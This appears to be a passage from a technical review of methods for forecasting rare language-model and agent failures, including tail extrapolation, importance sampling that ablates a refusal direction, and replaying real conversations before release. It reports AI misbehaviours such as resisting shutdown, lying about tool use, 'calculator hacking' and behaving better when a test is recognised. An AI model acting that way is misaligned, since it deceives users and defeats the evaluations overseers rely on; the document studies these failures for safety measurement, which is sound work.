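The forecast is sensitive to the few queries it is based on. If the riskiest test query had a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 2,400. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

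Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, forecast as Q(n).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. It equals 1/n′, where n′ is the number of queries at which Q(n′) reaches τ.
- The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

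In the example, about one query in 1.7 billion would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time. The aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, the worst-query risk is one in a million but the aggregate risk is 9.5%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

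Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. The second was choosing a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown, in 107 multiple-choice questions. For these questions, the researchers used about 100,000 different system prompts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model.

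In both cases they fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries or prompts. For the worst-query risk, they then forecast the result for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is ten times too high or too low.

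| Behaviour and quantity | Tail fit | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choice, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choice, behaviour frequency | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail fit beat the baseline in every row, but an average error of 1.7 is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 to bring the average up to 1.7. The average error fell by about 0.7 when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

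The error for misaligned choices is very small partly because of easy cases, in which some test prompts already made the model choose the misaligned action more than half the time. In cases with no such prompts, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline.

For most of the dangerous-information results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes many. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword. The average error in the worst-query risk was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 when they assumed that the worst future query would be as bad as the worst test query. This experiment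 covered no more than 10,000 queries and, with at most 500 answers per query, could not measure probabilities much below one in 500.

Jones and colleagues seem optimistic in thinking the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they reached.

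### Measuring very small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, developed a way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just a fixed sentence, with less computation. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

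Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to produce harm at least once in 10,000 attempts, even from a safe model. The Olmo result suggests that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 answers from that model. Very small estimates could still be largely due to judging errors.

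To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model, sample k answers from it, and correct for how much more likely it was to give each answer:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ hᵢ × P(answer i from the original) / P(answer i from the unsafe version)

Here hᵢ is 1 if the judge calls answer i harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the unsafe version gives the same answer 20% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Out of 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are harmful, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

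Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by changing the network's internal activity while it runs. They treat the difference between its average activity on harmful and harmless requests as a direction associated with refusing, and partly remove that direction. If they remove too much, the altered model gives harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give. These answers have weights near zero, and the answers that matter to the estimate come up too rarely. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch to the original after the first few words, and choose the settings likely to give the steadiest estimates.

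With this method, 500 to 1,000 samples gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check probabilities far below one in 10,000, and the paper lists estimates as low as five in a trillion. Confirming an estimate that low directly would take hundreds of billions of samples. The method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

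### From one wording to another

A precise probability for one query may be a poor guide to the probability for another. Angell and colleagues asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

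They then tested whether estimates for some wordings could predict the risk from others. They randomly split the 7,725 rewritten queries into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), which stood in for future use. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n new queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of evaluation queries have a harm probability above 10%, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries also exceeds 10% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues report that such predictions closely matched the results on the deployment set.

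This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The formula uses the observed distribution without extending its tail, so it gives zero for any τ above the highest probability in the evaluation set. Both sets also contained rewordings of the same requests. If the rewordings were split without regard to request, the evaluation set contained an average of 7 or 8 of each request's 25 rewordings, and the chance that it contained none for a particular request was about one in 7,500. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. Holding out whole requests would test whether it can also predict the effect of new requests.

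### When future queries are different

Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, and they did not test what happens when this is false. Even when the distribution stays the same, the tail can change shape beyond the sampled queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including it, but 100,000 queries have an 86% chance. The line in the earlier example, fitted to queries without the trick, would predict a worst query that works once in 2,400 attempts instead of half the time, and the ten fitted points would not reveal the error.

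People who want a harmful answer also learn from their failures. The experiments used queries written without access to the target model's replies, and the aggregate-risk formula counts one answer per query. A real attacker who found the query with a 1-in-2,400 chance could send it 5,000 times and have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker then posted the query online, it could go from being one of the rarest to being common. The model's behaviour would then have changed the operational profile, so a sample taken before release could not have represented the new profile.

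Ordinary use changes too, especially when a product gains new tools or a more capable model attracts new kinds of work. A developer with records of real conversations can measure how much this matters from one release to the next.

### Replaying real conversations

Before releasing several of its GPT-5 models, OpenAI forecast how often they would misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the procedure. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Automated graders check the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model to measure the rate of each kind.

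OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and programs that call the models directly. Across three releases, it reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, with a median error of a factor of 1.5.

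The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, which the researchers made by replaying conversations with GPT-5.2. Rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
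| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast for this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The replay predicted that the behaviour would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

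A forecast is only useful if it beats simpler ones, the simplest of which assumes that rates won't change. The replay was closer to the observed rate than GPT-5.2's old rate was for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The researchers had chosen in advance to score each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed counts, and on that score the replay was no better on average (p = 0.66). Much of its shortfall came from invented facts, and without that category its total score would have been better than the old rate's.

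The replay did better when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate than the old rate for 8 of 11 behaviours. However, this comparison favours the replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour in the group. Nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in it.

A more informative comparison is with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine kinds of forbidden content. Over three releases, the replay correctly predicted whether each kind would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 16. For the 13 larger changes, the replay was right in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. When deciding whether to release a model, a developer may find it more useful to know which problems will get worse than to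 know their exact rates.

OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the researchers revised them after the release. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before looking at the measured rates. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the baselines. The original forecasts also failed to beat the old rates on average, so the revisions don't explain that failure.

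### Where the replay went wrong

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The users and the model are the same, so any difference between the replayed and real rates must come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

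This suggests that queries change slowly enough for such forecasts, at least between similar chat models released a few months apart. The evidence does not cover products that gain a major new ability. Misbehaviour rates for a single deployed model also varied from week to week, often by more than they differed between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this.

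If graders miss the same share of failures before and after release, comparing the forecast with the measured rate won't reveal those misses, because both figures will be too low by the same factor.

Outside researchers usually have no access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 64% of cases, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. That is better than guessing, but a regulator would probably want higher accuracy before relying on it.

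The method is harder to apply to agents, which read and change files as they work. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. When the simulating model also had a copy of the original code and records of past tool responses, a third model could hardly distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave misbehaviour rates similar to those in the real sessions. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no rates measured afterwards.

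### Models that recognise a test

All these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In an earlier study, OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against covert behaviour, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the rate might have fallen partly because the model had become better at recognising tests, and that rare but serious failures remained.

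Extrapolation can't correct for a model behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers in real use but only once in 100,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. The measured rate is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and a larger test of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of that wrong figure.

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. These figures don't measure how much a model's behaviour changes during a test, because a model that can identify tests when asked may not do so otherwise. But a model that can't distinguish replayed conversations from real use has little opportunity to treat them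 differently.

### Failures too rare to replay

Replay cannot measure behaviours below a certain frequency, a limit the extreme-value method was designed to overcome. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, though a failure at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. The one-in-ten-million behaviour from the start of this section has only a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million conversations.

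New kinds of misbehaviour must be more common still to be detected, because an auditor has to notice them without knowing what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour is nearly certain to appear that often in 700,000 conversations if it occurs in at least about one in 35,000. The audit found nothing new in real use of GPT-5.4. It would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but that is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

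Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in ten million, and only in the one in 1,000 that concerns weapons. The failure rate among weapons conversations is then one in 10,000, so replaying a million of them should produce about 100 failures. The developer would divide the resulting rate by 1,000 to get the rate for all conversations. This works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures are, since any in conversations about cooking would be missed.

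## Language models and agents under changing patterns of use

Correcting for oversampled weapons conversations is one case of reweighting by operational profile, which means weighting a model's failure rate on each kind of task by how often a particular group does that kind of task. The result is an average, so it can be low even if the worst query is dangerous.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones.

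| Users | Routine tasks | Unusual tasks | Failure rate | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 1.9% | 15% |
| Group B | 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 0.35% |

Group B's failure rate is only about three times group A's, but its chance of 100 clean tasks is about forty times lower.

If the two groups are the same size, their average failure rate is 3.7%, which is not the rate of either group. If every user had that rate, each would have a 2.3% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. Because the groups' rates differ, about 7.5% of users would do so, nearly all of them in group A.

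Reweighting needs enough data on each kind of task. Suppose group A's log has 9 failures in 900 routine tasks and 10 in 100 unusual ones. Group A's estimated failure rate is 1.9%, give or take 0.8 percentage points. If half of group B's tasks are unusual, reweighting the same log gives B a rate of 5.5%, give or take 3 points. The margin is wider because B's estimate depends more on the 100 unusual tasks. B's chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure could then be anywhere from about 0.014% to 8%. If the log contains no unusual tasks, no weighting can help, as Zhao points out.

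### Users with the same tasks

Two users with the same mix of tasks can get different reliability if they word their requests differently. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This was the largest gap they found, and it doesn't show how often real users choose a bad format. The failure rate for one kind of task is therefore an average across formats, weighted by how often each is used. If a model fails on 2% of billing questions typed as sentences and 30% of those pasted from a spreadsheet, a customer who pastes half of their questions has a failure rate of 16%.

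Users also differ in what they count as a failure. An email that is too blunt for one person may suit another, so the two would record different failure rates for the same emails.

Zhao concludes that a reliability figure should be reported for a stated group of users rather than for a model. He compares most benchmarks to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and reliability testing to the driving exam. A benchmark score therefore doesn't measure the failure rate for any particular group of users. His paper argues this without new data. The point matters less if a model's failure rate is similar for every kind of task and wording, because all users who agree on what a failure is will then get roughly the same reliability.

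### HIP-LLM

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to put this into practice. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete a stated number of future tasks without failure, if the tasks are drawn independently from a given operational profile.

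HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science. It assumes that success rates within a domain resemble one another, so a subdomain with few tests borrows evidence from its neighbours. Let μ be the typical success rate in the domain, and let ν measure how closely the subdomains cluster around it. If a model gets C out of N tasks right in one subdomain, the estimate of its success rate there is

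(C + μν) / (N + ν)

If μ is 0.9 and ν is 50, a model with 6 right answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 85%, because ten tests are weak evidence compared with the evidence from the rest of the domain. With 600 right answers out of 1,000, the estimate is 61%, close to the 60% the model scored. HIP-LLM estimates μ and ν from all the subdomains together.

The assessor also has to supply a prior for μ and ν. Like conservative Bayesian inference, HIP-LLM does not require an exact one. It accepts ranges, repeats the calculation for many priors within them, and reports the lowest and highest results. The assessor needs to choose the ranges carefully because they can include priors much more pessimistic than intended. In one example, the assessor expects a success rate of 80% to 90% and represents this with *a* between 8 and 18 and *b* between 2 and 4, where the expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*),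 but *a* = 8 and *b* = 4 give a rate of only 67%.

HIP-LLM then weights each subdomain by its share of use. If the shares are also uncertain, it represents them with probability distributions. If the weighted success rate is p, the chance of completing n tasks without a failure is pⁿ, averaged over the remaining uncertainty about p.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried this on four models and four public benchmarks, two of Python programming and two of reading comprehension. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the yes/no reading questions right but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. The table reweights these scores for two kinds of reader, without accounting for error in the scores.

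| Model | Share of multiple-choice questions | Success rate | Chance of 10 questions without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 87% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 89% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 85% | 19% |

Someone who asks mostly yes/no questions would hardly notice a difference between the models, but someone who asks mostly multiple-choice questions would notice one within minutes. GPT-4o's low score is strange, however, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini got 82.0% on the same questions. The scoring program may, for example, have rejected answers in a format that only GPT-4o used.

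The paper ranks GPT-4o second overall of the four models, but by its published scores and weights GPT-4o comes last, at about 68%, with the other three at 80% or 81%. The weights come from the sizes of the benchmarks, not from anyone's actual use, so reading comprehension makes up 85% of "use" only because those benchmarks contain more questions.

In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, HIP-LLM's central estimates from 1,900 tasks ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when given the correct profile. A much simpler model that treated each subdomain separately estimated 57.8%, so HIP-LLM was no more accurate, though its range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. In a larger simulation, two of HIP-LLM's published medians lie outside their own 90% intervals, which is impossible, so at least some of those figures are wrong.

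HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a fresh chat. To test this assumption, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues represented the effect of memory by raising the assumed success rate on the yes/no questions from 91.5% to as much as 94.5%. This changes the average but doesn't make failures cluster, which might happen if one wrong answer made the next more likely. Their study excludes agents, whose memory and tools link each task to the one before.

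### Task length as exposure

An agent can fail at any point in a task, so a longer task has more chances to fail. The simplest model treats the task's length t as exposure and assumes a constant failure rate, or hazard, λ, so the chance of success is exp(−λt).

Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that AI agents roughly follow this curve. He described it by its half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half of the time, with length measured by how long a person would need. An agent with a half-life of one hour should complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of 19-minute tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute.

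If tasks become four times as long, the model predicts that the new success rate will be the old one raised to the fourth power, which is easy to check.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports data that can test this. The researchers gave ten open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times under each of two control programs, for a total of 23,392 runs. Short tasks take people up to 5 minutes and long ones take 30 to 120 minutes. The table applies the fourth-power rule to the runs with the standard control program.

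| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
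| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models tested by Khanal and colleagues did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reliability falls faster than predicted, and highlight Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks when the prediction was 33.0%. Even that result is weak evidence, because the model's success rate on short tasks has a margin of error of 8.6 percentage points either way, which puts the prediction anywhere from 20% to 51%.

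The factor of four is also only an assumption. By the study's definitions, long tasks take people at least six times as long as short ones, so the prediction for Qwen3 30B is at most 19.0%, and the model did slightly better. The longest tasks, of two hours or more, are at least 24 times as long as the short ones. With a constant hazard, DeepSeek V3 would complete at most 17% of them, but it completed 79.8%. All ten models beat the constant-hazard forecast on these tasks, most by a wide margin.

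The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of an agent's exposure to failure. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Their partial-credit score, which counts completed subtasks, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on the document tasks.

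Differences in difficulty also slow the decline, much as unequal faults did in Musa's System 1. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 0.05 per hour and the other half a hazard of 1 per hour. The agent completes 66% of one-hour tasks, so the fourth-power rule predicts 19% for four-hour tasks. But the agent would complete 42% of them, because it would still complete most of the easy tasks while failing nearly all the difficult ones.

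Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls they found to persistent errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. But if a single error ruins a task, persistence would raise the success rate for a given error rate, because errors that come in bursts leave more tasks with no errors, as in the Klotz model. Persistence would lower the success rate only if agents could usually recover from isolated errors.

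Although the constant-hazard model does badly here, the data support calculating reliability separately for each user. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, GLM-4.5 Air completed 77.3% of software tasks and 50.0% of web research tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 12.1% and 68.2%. A user with only these two kinds of task would complete more of them with Llama if less than about 22% were software, and with GLM otherwise.

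An agent's performance also depends on its control program. Replacing the standard program with one that let agents keep notes reduced Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score on the longer tasks from 0.85 to 0.71, and it helped none of the ten models. A forecast for an agent should therefore include the control program as a covariate, even if the underlying model stays the same.

A log can also leave out long tasks. In a trial run of the study, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which made their apparent success rates up to 15% too high.

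### Markov chains from step logs

A model of individual steps avoids the problem with human time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents software called TraceToChain, which turns an agent's step log into a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. It has four stages:

1. Describe each step by features such as the tool, any error code, and whether the step is a retry.
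2. Group similar steps into states, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying.
3. Count how often each state leads to every other state, to success or to failure, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Check that the chain fits the log before using it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent alternates between planning and calling a tool. After planning, it calls a tool 90% of the time and gives up 10% of the time. After a tool call, it returns to planning 50% of the time, succeeds 45% of the time and fails 5% of the time. If x is the chance of eventual success from planning and y the chance from a tool call, then

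x = 0.9y and y = 0.5x + 0.45

so x is 74%. With a limit of four steps, it would be 59%. The chain can also predict the effect of a repair. If a backup tool sends the 5% of failed calls back to planning, x rises to 80%.

These answers assume that only the agent's current state affects what happens next. In the example, a tool call has a 45% chance of success whether it is the agent's first or its tenth. But real agents get stuck, and Khanal and colleagues had to stop runs in which an agent made the same tool call three times within six steps. An analyst could add states such as "third retry", but would need enough data to estimate the probabilities for each one.

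TraceToChain therefore compares the predicted number of steps to success with the actual number, and then tests whether a model that also uses the previous step fits better. On 15 simulated logs in which the previous step did matter, only the second check detected the problem, and it did so in all 15.

The main results in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* come from simulated logs. For each of seven agent designs, the researchers generated 400 logs from Markov chains with some noise added, fitted a chain to half of the logs and predicted the rest. The predicted share of successes by a given step was never wrong by more than 5.3 percentage points. This shows that the software can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but it provides no evidence that real agents behave like one. The paper acknowledges this and leaves tests on real agent logs to future work.

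The paper also derives the Goel-Okumoto curve as a special case. Suppose an agent has only one working state and at each step succeeds with probability μ or fails with probability ε. The chance that it has succeeded by step d is

μ/(μ + ε) × [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

If both probabilities are very small and ε is much smaller than μ, this is close to 1 − exp(−μd), which has the Goel-Okumoto shape. For example, if μ is 1% and ε is 0.01%, both formulas give 63% after 100 steps. If ε is also 1%, the exact formula gives 43%, so the Goel-Okumoto curve no longer applies.

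The resemblance is mathematical, so it doesn't justify fitting a growth model to an agent's failures. In the original model, the curve gives the number of failures as engineers find and repair faults. Here it gives the share of tasks that an unchanged agent has completed. Reliability growth in an agent would appear as a change in μ and ε from one version to the next.

### Several agents on one task

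Running several agents on the same task can improve reliability. If three agents each fail on 10% of tasks, all three will fail on only 0.1%, provided their failures are independent. But agents can easily share a cause of failure, such as an ambiguous instruction or an outdated price list, so Butler and Finelli's objection to the same calculation for flight software applies here too. In the last column below, all the agents fail on the same 5% of tasks, and each still fails on 10% overall.

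| Number of agents | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Adding more agents after the second hardly helps. A majority vote among three agents would be wrong 2.8% of the time if they failed independently, but 5.8% of the time with the shared cause.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves a general version of this for repeated runs of one agent that share some condition, such as the difficulty of the task. If R is the average success rate, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − R)^k, and the chance that all of them succeed is at least R^k. The bounds equal the true chances only if the shared condition does not affect the success rate.

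Benchmark results suggest the difference can be very large. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 one attempt at each of 257 programming tasks, and it solved 47.1%. With three attempts it solved 49.4%, whereas it would have solved 85% if the attempts had failed independently. It failed all three attempts on nearly all the tasks it had failed with one. Some of these tasks may have had faulty tests that no correct program could pass, but for the user that is also a shared cause of failure.

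The opposite effect appears when every run has to succeed. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on 1.9% of tasks. It did so on 25%, because many of its successes were on tasks that it could do almost every time. Compared with independent failures, shared conditions therefore make backup agents less useful but make a chain of agents that all have to succeed more reliable.

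Even when one of several agents gets the right answer, a person or program still has to identify it. A programming task may come with tests that do this, but a customer who gets conflicting answers about a refund from three agents has no such test. If two of the agents read the same outdated policy, a majority vote will choose the wrong answer.

Splitting a long task into short ones helps if the agent can detect a failed part and try it again. Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting and suggest that it could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 79.8% on the longest tasks to as much as 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But every part has to succeed, so with four independent parts and no retries, the rate would be 0.929⁴, or 74.5%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task. One independent retry for each part would raise the rate to 98%, but the gain would be small if retries failed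 as consistently as Sonnet's did on the programming tasks.

Another option is to give each agent the tasks it does best. On an even mix of long software and web tasks, GLM-4.5 Air alone would complete about 64%. Sending the web tasks to Llama 3.3 70B would raise this to 73%, and the gain does not depend on the two agents failing independently. The operator has to recognise the type of task in advance, and should also check whether a single better agent would do, since DeepSeek V3 alone would complete 78% of the same mix.

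### Testing the profile on a real log

None of these figures comes from a deployment log. The results for HIP-LLM and for long tasks come from benchmarks, and the Markov results come from simulated logs. Khanal and colleagues' agents searched the live web, but on tasks the researchers had written.

Zhao warns that deployment logs may contain few examples of important tasks, and that users report only some failures. For agents, he suggests treating the whole assignment as one unit, with a clear start and end. The log would have to record the agent's tools and permissions, any help from people, and any harmful actions the agent takes, even if its final answer is right. The tools need their own version numbers because they can change while the model stays the same.

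Zhao also proposes judging an operational profile by whether it helps to predict later outcomes. An operator with two months of data could forecast April's failures from March's failure rate for each kind of task and April's mix of tasks. Suppose the users in March were group A and the 1,000 tasks in April were split evenly between routine and unusual. Reweighting March's rates by April's mix predicts 55 failures, while March's overall rate predicts 19, so one month would usually be enough to show which forecast is better.

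## Public records of service outages and AI agent incidents

Language model providers list their outages on public status pages, and Meta has published failure records from the computer clusters it uses to train models. Both sources include exposure, in days of service or machine time, so a reader can calculate a failure rate from them. Public collections of AI incidents describe worse events, but they don't record how much people used the systems.

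### Outages at language-model services

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) collects every report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI posted on their status pages up to 31 August 2024. The reports cover eight services, for between 11 and 43 months each. An incident is an operational problem that may interrupt a service, and an outage is a period when some or all users can't reach it. The time between failures runs from the start of one incident to the start of the next, and repair time runs from the start of an incident until the provider declares it resolved.

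The table shows five of the services. An API is the interface through which other programs call a model.

| Service | Mean days between incidents | Median days | Median if the rate were constant | Mean hours to resolve | Median hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI API | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Anthropic API | 5.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
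| Character.AI | 8.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Incidents cluster at all eight services. If they occurred at a constant rate, the median gap between them would be 0.693 times the mean, but the real medians are lower. At Anthropic, 35% of gaps were shorter than a day, while a constant rate with the same mean would give 17%. After one incident, a customer should expect the next sooner than the average gap. Repair times are also uneven. Providers resolved over 90% of incidents within 10 hours, but 6% to 8% lasted more than a day.

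Part of the clustering follows the working week. OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, and all the services had most of their incidents between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. More people use the services at those times, and engineers probably release more changes. Status pages don't list requests or releases, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT fails less often than Claude. ChatGPT does have the longer median gap between incidents, but its mean gap is shorter. The mean determines how many incidents to expect, which is about 7.5 a month for ChatGPT and 6.3 for Claude. Both rankings depend on what each company chooses to announce. Nearly a third of Anthropic's reports have the lowest impact rating, compared with a seventh of OpenAI's.

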